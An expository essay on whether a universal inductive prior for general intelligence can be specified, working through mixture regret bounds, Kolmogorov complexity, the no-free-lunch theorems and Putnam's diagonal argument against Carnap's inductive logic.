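# Can the right inductive priors for general intelligence be specified?

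## Priors, inductive bias and three meanings of "universal"

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as predicting tomorrow's weather from past weather or the next term of a sequence from its opening terms. Machine learning automates such reasoning, and philosophers have disputed its justification since David Hume raised the problem of induction in the eighteenth century. Logic alone cannot justify the inference, because more than one rule fits whatever a learner has seen so far.

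At least two rules produce the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. One doubles each term, so the next term is 32. The other counts the most pieces a disc can be divided into when straight lines join every pair of points marked on its edge. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, but six points give 31. The first five terms therefore can't show which rule produced them. A sixth term would distinguish these two, but other pairs of rules agree on six terms and differ on the seventh.

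Telling a learner to pick the simpler rule leaves open what counts as simpler. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example using the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round after 18 as a clock does after 12. A learner sees that an unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess where it sends 0. The rule f(x) = x gives 0. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, since the added product is zero at exactly the three observed inputs, but it gives 9. Statisticians often advise choosing from a small family of rules, which is less likely to fit the data by luck. But each of these rules belongs to a family of 361, straight lines in one case and cubics with the same two leading terms in the other, so the advice does not favour either rule. Only the family of cubics looks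 rigged, and nothing in the three observations explains why.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one continuation of its data to another that fits the data equally well. The word "bias" is neutral here. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, repeats a definition from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, which says that the bias consists of the assumptions one would have to add to the data for the learner's conclusions to follow logically. For example, a program that sees one white swan and then predicts that every swan will be white needs the extra premise that all swans have the same colour, which is a good premise if it is true.

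### Priors and updating

A prior is an inductive bias written as a probability weight on each hypothesis before any data are seen. Bayesian updating multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescales the weights so they sum to one. Suppose a learner starts with weight 0.9 on doubling and 0.1 on the disc. Both rules gave probability 1 to each of the first five terms, so after 16 the weights are still 0.9 and 0.1. The learner gives 32 a probability of 0.9 as the next term only because its prior favored doubling. If the next term is 31, the weight on doubling drops to zero.

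A prior also determines how a learner responds to evidence. Yudkowsky imagines an urn of ten red and white balls, drawn one at a time without replacement. One person knows that the urn holds five of each colour. Another believes that somebody picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and used it as the chance of red for every ball. Both give the first ball a 1/2 chance of being red. The first three balls all turn out to be red. The first person then lowers the chance that the next ball is red to 2/7, because two of the seven remaining balls are red. The second raises it to 4/5, because a run of reds suggests that the hidden number was high. A third person, who believes that each ball independently had a 1/4 chance of being red, stays at 1/4. Yudkowsky concludes that the prior over whole sequences does not change with experience, but determines how experience changes the forecasts.

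### Scoring a predictor

Comparing priors requires a score. The usual choice for probabilistic forecasts is log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits. If that probability was 1/2, the loss is 1 bit; if it was 1/4, the loss is 2 bits; if it was 1, the loss is zero; and if it was 0, the loss is infinite. Because logarithms turn products into sums, a predictor's total loss on a sequence depends only on the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

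Regret is a learner's total loss minus that of a specified rival on the same data, so it allows for how hard the problem is. No learner predicting a fair coin can lose less than about 1 bit per toss over the long run, but one that loses only that much may have no regret against any rival.

A mixture predictor averages the forecasts of many predictors by weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Suppose it holds two predictors at equal weight, and one gives rain a probability of 0.9 while the other says 0.5. The mixture says 0.7. If it rains, Bayesian updating moves the weights to about 0.64 and 0.36, and the next forecast leans towards the predictor that did better. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that averaging step by step in this way gives the same result as averaging, once and with the starting weights, the probabilities that the predictors assign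 to the whole sequence. That makes the central fact about mixtures very short to prove. Write $\nu_i(x)$ for the probability that predictor $i$ gives to the whole sequence $x$, $w_i$ for its starting weight, and $\xi(x)$ for the mixture's probability. Then

$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(x) \;\ge\; w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{\nu_i(x)} + \log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The first line holds because the sum contains the term on the right and no term is negative. The second line takes logarithms and flips the sign. The left side of the second line is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is predictor $i$'s total loss. The mixture's regret against any predictor in its pool is therefore at most log(1/w), where w is that predictor's starting weight. The proof requires no assumption about where the sequence came from.

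With 1,024 equally weighted predictors, each weight is 1/1,024 and the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than the best predictor, however many outcomes there are. The difference can reach the full 10 bits. Suppose each predictor assigns probability 1 to a different sequence of ten binary digits followed by endless zeros. The mixture then assigns probability 1/2 to each of the first ten digits and loses 1 bit on each. After those ten digits, only one predictor is consistent with the data, and if only zeros follow, the mixture loses nothing more.

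The pool can be infinite, provided its predictors can be listed and their weights sum to no more than one. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for example, the bound for the hundredth predictor is 100 bits. Because the total weight is limited, at most 1,024 predictors can have a bound of 10 bits or less, however large the pool is, and the choice of prior determines which ones do.

### Programs as hypotheses

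One way to decide is to treat hypotheses as computer programs and favour the short ones. Something is computable if some program can work it out and always finishes, however long it takes. The decimal digits of π are computable, since a program can produce any digit on request. Some programs never finish, and no program can tell in every case which ones will. Most infinite sequences are not computable, because all programs can be put in a list, but there are too many infinite sequences to fit in any list, even an infinite one.

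A program's length is defined only relative to a programming language. The reference machine is the universal computer that serves as that language, and "universal" here means only that it can imitate any other machine when given a suitable interpreter. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand such strings can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

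Changing the reference machine changes the lengths by at most a constant, since a program for one machine will run on another with an interpreter in front of it. Sterkenburg explains that for any two fixed machines, the two complexities per symbol converge as a sequence grows. But for a fixed sequence, the gap between the two complexities can be made as large as one likes by choosing different machines.

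Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can pass for a preference for simplicity. For any set of weights, there is a code that gives an item of weight w a name about log(1/w) bits long, so heavily weighted items get short names. This length is also the mixture's regret bound. By this argument, calling a hypothesis simple means that one has chosen a language in which its name is short. The Solomonoff prior weights every program by two to the power of minus its length, so it also leaves open which language to use.

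### Two kinds of adversary

Many of the results against universal learners involve an adversary that chooses the problem or the data to make a given learner fail. The adversary is usually a device in a proof, but it can be real, such as a spammer who studies a filter. Some adversaries read the learner's program and fix the whole problem before learning begins, while others respond to each prediction as it is made. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a rigged casino whose owner either sets every slot machine's payouts without regard to the gambler's moves or watches the gambler and adjusts them. They observe that the difference matters only if the gambler randomises. A deterministic learner always makes the same predictions from the same data, so an adversary who has the program can run it in advance and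 write down the whole sequence that will make it fail before the first round.

Randomising can help a learner a great deal. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, considers a learner that must answer 0 or 1 in each round and is compared with two rivals, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. If an adversary sees each answer and then declares the opposite correct, the learner is wrong every time, while the better rival is wrong at most half the time. Over 10,000 rounds the learner therefore makes at least 5,000 more mistakes than that rival, a result Shalev-Shwartz credits to Cover. Suppose instead that the learner flips a coin with odds it can adjust, and the adversary must commit to each correct answer before the coin lands. Even if the adversary knows the learner's method and all its earlier flips, a suitable method for setting the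 odds keeps the learner's expected excess over the better rival below about 59 mistakes.

Under log loss, the mixture does not need to randomize, because its forecasts already spread probability across the possible outcomes. Its bound holds for every sequence, including those chosen by an adversary. An adversary can still make the mixture's total loss grow without limit by always picking the outcome to which the mixture gave the lower probability. Every predictor in the pool then does badly too, because its total loss can be lower than the mixture's by at most a constant specific to that predictor.

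### Three meanings of "universal"

Whether a universal learner exists depends on what it has to achieve, and writers use the word for at least three different achievements.

The most demanding meaning of "universal" is accuracy everywhere, or predicting well on every logically possible problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a small example in which someone guesses on each of three mornings whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories, and accuracy everywhere would mean few errors in all eight. But each history matches another until the third morning and then differs, so a third guess that is right for one is wrong for the other. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an adversary can keep every learner from doing better than guesswork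 simply by choosing each correct answer at random.

Universal reliability is a weaker requirement. A predictor is universally reliable if, on every computable pattern, the probability it assigns to the actual next outcome approaches 1. Sterkenburg extends the requirement to patterns that involve chance, provided a program can compute the true probabilities. The predictor's forecasts must then converge on those probabilities with probability 1. Neither version limits how long convergence may take, and both assume that the patterns in the world are computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish, who quipped that nature, as far as he knew, is not subject to the computability restrictions that bind statisticians.

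Universal optimality restricts the rival predictors instead of the world. A predictor is universally optimal if it never does much worse than any rival in a stated class, whatever the data. If every method people could run is computable, then the computable predictors are the natural class, and an optimal predictor would succeed wherever any usable method did. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's attempt to defend induction, which gave up on showing that induction must work and tried to show that it works if any method does. The mixture's bound guarantees this kind of optimality relative to the predictors in its pool. If they all predict a sequence badly, the bound doesn't ensure that the mixture will predict it well.

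A predictor can be reliable without being optimal. Suppose a forecaster gives the correct outcome a probability of 1 − 1/(2t) at step t. This probability approaches 1, as reliability requires, but the forecaster's total loss grows without limit, passing 10 bits within a million steps and 20 within a trillion. A rival that was certain of the correct outcomes from the start would lose nothing. However, a predictor whose regret against each computable rival stays below some fixed number must converge on every computable sequence, because one of those rivals always predicts correctly with certainty and has no loss.

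A sound impossibility proof can therefore rule out a prior that is universal in one sense but not in another. Each such result has to be checked separately against accuracy everywhere, universal reliability and universal optimality.

Researchers disagree about whether any prior deserves to be called universal. On what Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view, rationality governs how a person's degrees of belief fit together and change, but it does not constrain the prior, and any prior will suit some circumstances and fail in others. Advocates of Solomonoff's approach think that a prior over programs avoids this problem. The dispute also matters to people trying to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents to make AI systems safe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from an idealised agent that uses the Solomonoff prior and that no computer could run. Kosoy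 adds that the priors known to allow nearly optimal behaviour in a feasible amount of time usually contain no preference for simplicity and are too poor to describe the real world. It remains unclear whether anyone can specify, before seeing any data, a single prior that would serve a general intelligence, and in which of the three senses it would be universal.

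## The uniform prior and the no-free-lunch theorems

A learner whose prior gives every possible function the same weight never learns anything about inputs it has not seen, even though that prior seems unbiased. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning build on this fact, and some people cite them as proof that no general-purpose learner can exist.

In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a die to explain the problem. One person creates a function by secretly rolling the die once for each input and writing down the result as the output. A second person is told some of the outputs and has to guess another. The known outputs don't help, because no roll affects any other.

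### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs. A function picks one output for each input, so there are kⁿ functions. A learner that has seen the outputs at m inputs can discard every function that disagrees with them. The other n − m inputs can still have any outputs in any combination, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions remain. Now pick one unseen input and one possible output for it. That leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the remaining functions give that output, and the number is the same whichever output one picks. Under the uniform prior, each output therefore has probability

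$$\frac{k^{\,n-m-1}}{k^{\,n-m}}=\frac{1}{k},$$

which is what it had before the learner saw any data.

In the 19-point example of Ebtekar and colleagues, 19¹⁹ functions, about 2 × 10²⁴, map the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. Learning that 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves cuts this to 19¹⁶, about 288 quintillion. For each of the 19 possible answers at 0, exactly 19¹⁵ of the remaining functions, about 15 quintillion, give that answer. The rule f₁(x) = x and its rival cubic therefore belong to equally large groups. More data of the same kind would not help. If the learner saw 18 of the 19 inputs map to themselves, 19 functions would remain, and f₁ would still have a probability of 1/19.

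The uniform prior is also a mixture predictor, with weight 1/19¹⁹ on each function, so the regret bound for mixtures applies to it. The bound is about 81 bits, the same as the loss from guessing blindly at all 19 points, so it holds but guarantees no improvement over blind guessing.

Statisticians who test hypotheses instead of using priors face the same difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician who picks a random function that fits the data, tries it on some held-out inputs, and repeats until a function passes. The function that passes is still random at every other input. Restricting the search to cubics doesn't help, because 19 of them fit the three observations (counting straight lines as cubics whose leading terms are zero), and they give 19 different answers at 0. A preference for low degree would select f₁, but that preference would do very badly on another function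 that is simple to describe, the one that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten.

David Hume argued that logic cannot justify induction, because no contradiction follows from supposing that the future will differ from the past. Experience cannot justify it either, because an appeal to past success already assumes that the past is a guide. Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of the first half of this argument. The twentieth-century philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a further problem: even if patterns do continue, one still has to know which patterns. Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald not examined by then must be green to fit the first description and blue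 to fit the second.

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the original theorems in the 1990s. They measured a learner's error only on inputs outside its training data and averaged it over all functions, weighting each equally. This average error is the same for every learner, and it is 1/2 when there are two possible labels. In the oatmeal example of Sterkenburg and Grünwald, there are 128 possible methods of guessing. Each makes no mistakes in one of the eight histories, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. A method that predicts yesterday's result will repeat has the same distribution of mistakes as one that predicts it will change.

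### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a bias's record of success is no use to a learner that started without a bias. People often defend a bias by such a record, arguing for example that a preference for simple rules has worked on many problems and so should work on the next one.

Suppose a learner meets a series of problems, each a function on the 19 points, and sees each function in full before the next arrives. If we number the 19¹⁹ possible functions, the series is itself a function from positions in the series to these numbers, so the same counting argument applies. However many problems the learner has seen, the possible continuations divide equally among all 19¹⁹ functions for the next problem. A learner that has met f₁ a thousand times in a row gives it no more weight next time than any other function.

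Natural selection cannot supply the missing bias by itself, as Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate with an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes one fixed function on the 19 points. Each day has one input x, and a creature survives only if its function maps x to itself. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions are equally common at the start, one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives each day, and the rate is no higher on day four. Selection removes the creatures that fail just as Bayesian updating removes the hypotheses that fail, so the initial population acts as the prior. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a real initial population would not be uniform, because molecules form simple computing circuits more often than complicated ones. Selection would then favour creatures that also do well on new inputs, but only because of a bias that existed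 before selection began.

This result is also about a uniform prior, but over series of problems. A learner that gives some weight to its problems being alike does learn from its record. Experience can therefore improve a bias but cannot create the first one. Ebtekar and colleagues propose starting from whatever is easy to reach given the information a learner already has.

### A labelling that defeats any given learner

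An average over all functions includes many that nobody would want to learn. Statistical learning theory has a version of the theorem that doesn't use this average. In this version, a learner must classify inputs as 0 or 1. It receives m examples, each a randomly drawn input with its correct label, and then chooses a rule for classifying inputs. Its error is the probability that the rule mislabels a new input drawn in the same way.

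Suppose the number of training examples, m, is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then for every learner there is a labelling and a way of drawing the inputs for which some rule makes no errors, but the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. The theorem with these constants comes from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises it so that a computer can check the proof.

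Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, gives a short proof. Choose 2m inputs, make them equally likely, and label each one by tossing a fair coin. The learner sees at most m different inputs, so a new draw has at least a 1/2 chance of being one it has not seen. On such an input the training data carry no information about the coin, and the learner is wrong half the time. Its average error over all the coin tosses is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An average of 1/4 requires at least one labelling on which the learner's expected error is 1/4 or more. Keep that labelling and forget the coins. Let p be the chance that the learner's error on it is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in the rest, so

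$$\frac14 \;\le\; p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot\frac18, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\;\ge\;\frac17.$$

The coin tosses amount to a uniform prior, but they appear only in the proof. The conclusion is about a single labelling, and another learner, such as one that always outputs that labelling, would get it exactly right.

The condition on m is easy to meet. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, and no one could collect half of them. When the learner has seen only a tiny fraction of the inputs, the same argument gives an expected error close to 1/2 on the worst labelling.

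As Sutherland points out, the labelling on which a learner fails depends on both the learner and the number of examples. With more examples the learner may succeed on that labelling, but it will then fail on a different one. The theorem therefore rules out accuracy everywhere, because no fixed number of examples is enough for every labelling. It does not rule out universal reliability, which sets no limit on the number of examples. It is also consistent with the mixture's regret bound. For a mixture over all labellings of 2m inputs, that bound is 2m bits, which is the loss from guessing each label by coin toss.

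Sutherland's version also applies to smaller families of labellings, as long as the family includes every possible labelling of some set of 2m inputs. The VC dimension of a family is the size of the largest set of inputs for which it includes every possible labelling. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner with enough random examples can come close to the best labelling in the family, however the inputs are drawn. If it is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every case. A learner can therefore avoid the theorem by using a family with finite VC dimension, but someone has to choose that family.

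### Whether the theorems need a uniform prior

Critics soon objected that by taking this average, Wolpert assumes what he sets out to prove. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, nobody can learn, so all methods tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a further observation by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz that, over infinite sequences of zeros and ones, the uniform prior gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no program can compute. Someone who holds this prior has the very strong opinion, before seeing any data, that the world certainly follows no computable pattern.

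Other priors could also be called uniform. In Yudkowsky's urn example, the person who came to expect more red after a run of reds had a uniform prior over frequencies instead of sequences. Schurz prefers a prior of this kind. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that statistical physics relies on a uniform distribution over patterns and that thousands of experiments support it. But physicists use that distribution for the arrangement of particles in a system whose laws they already know, so its success does not settle what prior to put on the laws.

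Wolpert's main reply is that the theorems do not need a uniform prior. If one averages over all priors instead of all functions, the learners tie again, so roughly speaking there are as many priors on which method A beats method B as the other way round. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this raises the same question about priors, namely why they should all count equally. The algebra supports them. A learner's expected error under a prior is a weighted sum over functions, so averaging it over many priors gives its expected error under the average prior. If all priors count equally, the average prior is the uniform one, and the new theorem reduces to the old one.

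Wolpert is right, however, that knowing the real world is non-uniform is not enough to choose a learner. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between methods, holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps whichever does best on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps whichever does worst. Wolpert applies both to a pair of methods, one that always predicts the more common label in its data and one that always predicts the less common label. If every input has the same label, cross-validation is always right and anti-cross-validation is always wrong. Since the two have the same average performance over all functions, anti-cross-validation must do better in some other worlds, such as one where the training inputs all have the label 1 and all other inputs have the label 0. Both of these worlds are very far from uniform, but cross-validation does better in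 the first and anti-cross-validation does better in the second.

One learner can also be safer than another when their average errors are equal. Suppose A's error is 0.3 lower than B's on 10 functions out of 100, and B's is about 0.033 lower than A's on the other 90. Their averages are the same, but A is never more than about 0.033 worse than B, while B is sometimes 0.3 worse than A. Wolpert calls such differences head-to-head distinctions and accepts that they are free lunches. The regret bound for mixtures is a guarantee of this type, so the theorems about averages do not contradict universal optimality. Wolpert doubts that head-to-head guarantees give anyone a reason to choose a method, because standard Bayesian decision theory ranks methods by their expected performance under a prior. But only someone who already has a prior they trust can use that ranking.

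### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker form of the theorem, which does not rely on an average. In this form, any method that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such method does well. They argue that this does not undermine standard machine learning, because many of its methods take a second input. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, takes the data and a family of rules chosen by the user, and returns the rule in that family that makes the fewest errors on the data.

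Methods of this kind come with guarantees relative to the family. If the examples are independent draws from one fixed source, the expected error of empirical risk minimisation exceeds that of the best rule in the family by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}},$$

where N is the number of rules and n the number of examples. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, the excess is at most 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most errors, ends up equally close to the worst rule in the family. To say that the two have equal justification is, in the view of Sterkenburg and Grünwald, an aberration.

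The guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's tie. If we label a very large set of inputs by coin toss, almost every rule written down beforehand will have an error close to 1/2. The best and worst rules in the family are then about equally bad, so it makes little difference which one a method finds.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Every inductive inference rests on some assumption, but it does not follow that they all rest on the same one. A doctor who predicts heart attacks and an engineer who predicts metal fatigue can each rely on what they know of their own field, without a general principle that nature is uniform.

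This defence works well for tools that experts apply to one problem at a time. But it assumes that someone can supply a suitable family, and a general intelligence would often have to find its own. If it chose a family by looking at the data, the choosing and fitting would together form a single method for getting from data to conclusions, and the theorem would apply to that method. If its designers fixed one family for every problem, that family would be the prior that needs justifying. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that each assumption needs an earlier one to support it, and that the line between method and model is hard to draw in deep neural networks. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Sterkenburg repeats that no model has an absolute justification.

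### A prior that favours short programs

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) replace the uniform prior over functions with the Solomonoff prior, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. They prove that some learner then has an average error below 1/2.

In their proof, the inputs are all the binary strings of a given length, and the learner sees the labels of all but k of them. A very short program prints ones forever, so the labelling that gives 1 to every input keeps at least a fixed share of the prior, however many inputs there are. Only 2ᵏ − 1 other labellings give 1 to every training input. Each of those gives 0 to at least one of the k unseen inputs, and a program has to specify which, so their weights shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. A learner that has seen only ones can therefore predict 1 and expect to be right.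 Across all the other labellings together, it can do at least as well as chance, so its overall error is below 1/2.

Lattimore and Hutter themselves call this result "extremely weak". The learner has already seen nearly every input, and its advantage over chance may be tiny. They prove a much stronger result for a classifier that picks the simplest function consistent with its training data. Suppose the true function takes 100 bits to describe, there are a million inputs, and the learner sees a random 1% of them. Their bound then limits its error to roughly 4% to 12%, depending on constants that they estimate at 100 to 500 bits each. No program can compute this classifier exactly, and it needs varied examples to work well. If the label of a four-bit string is its first bit, and the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule is "always 0", which is wrong on the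 other eight.

No-free-lunch results can also hold under a non-uniform prior. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, describes when this happens for algorithms that search for a function's best value. When the functions in a set are equally likely, all such algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the outputs of any function in the set always gives a function in the set. On the 19 points, a set with this property that contains f₁ must also contain every other way of pairing the 19 inputs with the 19 outputs, for a total of about 122 quadrillion functions. Igel and Toussaint report that only a negligible fraction of possible sets have this property, and that sets of practical interest are unlikely to.

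Lattimore and Hutter's free lunch thus depends on the weights they chose. They describe their bias as universal because it favours no type of structured problem over another. But it does favour structured problems over unstructured ones, and what counts as structured depends on the reference machine. They defend the weights on the grounds that scientists have found simple hypotheses to predict better than elaborate ones. A learner that began with a uniform prior over series of problems would not treat this past success as evidence for the weights.

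### Whether the world is a uniform draw

Byrnes thinks that the theorem has "basically nothing to do with AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because inventing a technology or carrying out a plan is nothing like guessing a randomly generated function. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues similarly in Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* that our universe is far more ordered than a random arrangement of atoms, and that human intelligence works in it. If the theorem ruled out machine intelligence, it would also rule out the human brain. Yudkowsky adds that some theorems of this general kind do limit what is possible in the real world, such as the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids perpetual motion.

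This is a good answer to anyone who uses the theorem to argue that capable AI cannot exist, since both sides agree that people can think. It helps less with choosing a prior, because a designer who knows that the world is ordered still does not know which kind of order to expect. Wolpert's two worlds are both perfectly ordered, yet they call for opposite methods. Sutherland says that we know from experience that some families of rules work better than others. A designer can build that knowledge into a machine, but it cannot justify a prior from nothing, because the designer must already learn from experience to have it.

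Byrnes also points out that even Solomonoff's method does worse than chance forever on some sequences of bits, and thinks a universe that behaved like that would be very strange. But for a learner that is a program, the bad cases need not be complicated. A second program can go through the labellings of 2m inputs in order, calculate the learner's expected error on each, and stop at the first labelling where that error is at least 1/4. Apart from the length needed to specify m, this program need be only slightly longer than the learner. The labelling it finds is computable and has a short description, so it could exist in an ordered world, and an adversary with the learner's code could choose it deliberately.

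## Putnam's argument: a sequence built to defeat any computable predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The proof uses an adversary that runs the predictor and then supplies whichever next bit the predictor considered less likely. Putnam was arguing against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who hoped that logic could determine the right prior.

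### What Carnap's inductive logic sought

Carnap held that evidence can partly entail a conclusion. Seeing only two-winged ravens so far does not guarantee that the next one will have two wings, but it supports that prediction to some degree. In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap treats this "degree of confirmation" as a logical relation between two sentences, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion.

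Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, describes how Carnap tried to find the numbers by treating like cases alike. The order of the observations should not matter, so two sequences of bits with the same number of 1s should be equally probable. Carnap also proposed that each possible number of 1s should be equally probable. Two bits can contain no 1s, one or two, so each count gets 1/3, and the sequences 01 and 10 get 1/6 each. Someone who has seen a single 1 then gives another 1 a probability of 1/3 divided by 1/2, which is 2/3. In general, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is

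$$\frac{\text{number of 1s so far}+1}{\text{number of bits so far}+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which the second person in Yudkowsky's urn example used to reach 4/5 after three red balls. Carnap also considered giving every sequence the same probability, but rejected this because it makes learning from experience impossible. He later replaced the 1 and the 2 in the formula with λ/2 and λ, where a larger λ makes the forecasts respond more slowly to the data.

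Putnam thought an adequate method had to meet two demands. First, it should eventually detect every computable pattern, because scientists' actual methods would. This is universal reliability on patterns that involve no chance. Second, it should be computable, or it would be "of no use to anybody".

### The proof

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no predictor can meet both demands. For any computable predictor p, the proof constructs an infinite sequence of bits. Before any bits have appeared, the probabilities p gives to 0 and 1 sum to one, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. The sequence starts with a bit to which p gives 1/2 or less. Each later bit is chosen the same way, using the probabilities p gives after seeing the bits so far.

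A program can carry out these steps, because it can run p, so the resulting sequence is computable. But p never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1\ldots x_t)\le \tfrac12\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\log_2\frac{1}{p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1\ldots x_t)}\;\ge\; n.$$

The probability p assigns to the correct bit therefore never approaches 1, so p is not universally reliable. It is also not universally optimal against all computable predictors, because one of them computes the same sequence in advance and has zero loss. The regret of p against that predictor is at least n bits after n steps.

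Sometimes a program can only approximate p's forecasts, so it may be unable to tell whether a probability is exactly 1/2. It can instead pick a bit whose probability is certainly below 0.51, which still gives p a log loss of at least 0.97 bits a step. Guessing at random does not help the predictor much. Legg (2006) notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the adversary can estimate how likely each guess is and choose the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than chance.

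Putnam's original demand was weaker than full computability. It required only that one can always compute how long a run of 1s would raise the forecast for another 1 above 1/2. An adversary can then write a run of that length, add a 0, and start again. Each 0 comes when the predictor gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, so the predictor never learns the pattern.

### Defeating Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule fails on a very simple sequence. It first gives each bit a probability of 1/2. If the adversary breaks ties in favour of 1, the sequence begins with a 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the adversary writes 0. After one 1 and one 0, the forecast returns to 1/2, and the adversary writes 1 again. This pattern repeats forever, producing the sequence 101010...

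Over the first ten bits, the rule gives the actual bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, 1/2, 4/9, 1/2 and 5/11. Their product is 1/2,772, so the total loss is about 11.4 bits, compared with 10 for giving every bit a probability of 1/2. After 1,000 bits the loss is about 1,004.7 bits, and the predictions still don't reflect the alternation because they depend only on how many 1s there have been, not their order. The same sequence defeats Carnap's later rules for every positive, finite λ.

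Adding a predictor for alternating bits limits the loss on 101010..., but the adversary can then build a new sequence against the mixture. Suppose the mixture gives weight 1/2 to Laplace's rule and 1/2 to an alternating predictor, which gives the first bit even odds and then gives probability 1 to each bit differing from the last. On 101010... this mixture loses at most 2 bits in total. When the adversary runs the mixture, the first forecast is a tie, so it writes 1. The mixture then gives 0 a probability of 2/3, the average of 1/3 and 1, so the adversary writes another 1. The alternating predictor gave this bit zero probability, so its weight falls to zero and only Laplace's rule is left. The resulting sequence is 1100101010..., and the mixture loses about 12.4 bits over the first ten bits of this sequence.

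If the alternating predictor instead gave a change of bit a probability of 0.9, it would keep some weight. The adversary's sequence would then begin 1100011001, and the mixture's total log loss on those ten bits would also be about 12.4 bits.

Belot (2020) proves in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* that any computable predictor that guesses 0 or 1 can be improved so that it learns everything it already learns, plus every sequence on any list that a program can produce. The improved predictor starts by following the old one. After a mistake, it switches to the earliest sequence on the list that fits the data, and after the next mistake it switches back, and so on. If either method would eventually stop making mistakes, so does the improved predictor. The improved predictor is also computable, so it can be improved again in the same way, but each new version is still defeated by some sequence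 and, as Putnam put it, "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

Sterkenburg points out that a mixture of all computable predictors exists mathematically and detects every computable pattern, but no program can compute it. If a program could list exactly the computable predictors, it could compute a mixture of them, and Putnam's proof would apply to that mixture. Solomonoff's predictor is an attempt to get around this difficulty, but Sterkenburg shows that a second diagonal proof applies to it.

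### Carnap's reply and Putnam's alternative

Carnap replied that an inductive method need not detect every computable pattern. Putnam had given the example of a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. As Sterkenburg explains, Carnap wanted to consider only "laws of finite span", in which each bit depends on a fixed number of the bits just before it. Putnam thought existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law, and that an adequate account of those methods therefore had to include it.

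Carnap's restriction removes the contradiction. A program can list all the sequences that follow a chance-free law of finite span, so a computable mixture can learn them all. The adversary can still defeat this mixture, but only with a sequence outside the class. Laplace's rule fails even under the restriction, because it cannot learn 101010..., which follows a law of finite span. The restriction also makes Carnap's logic depend on a judgement about which laws deserve consideration, and that judgement is an inductive bias.

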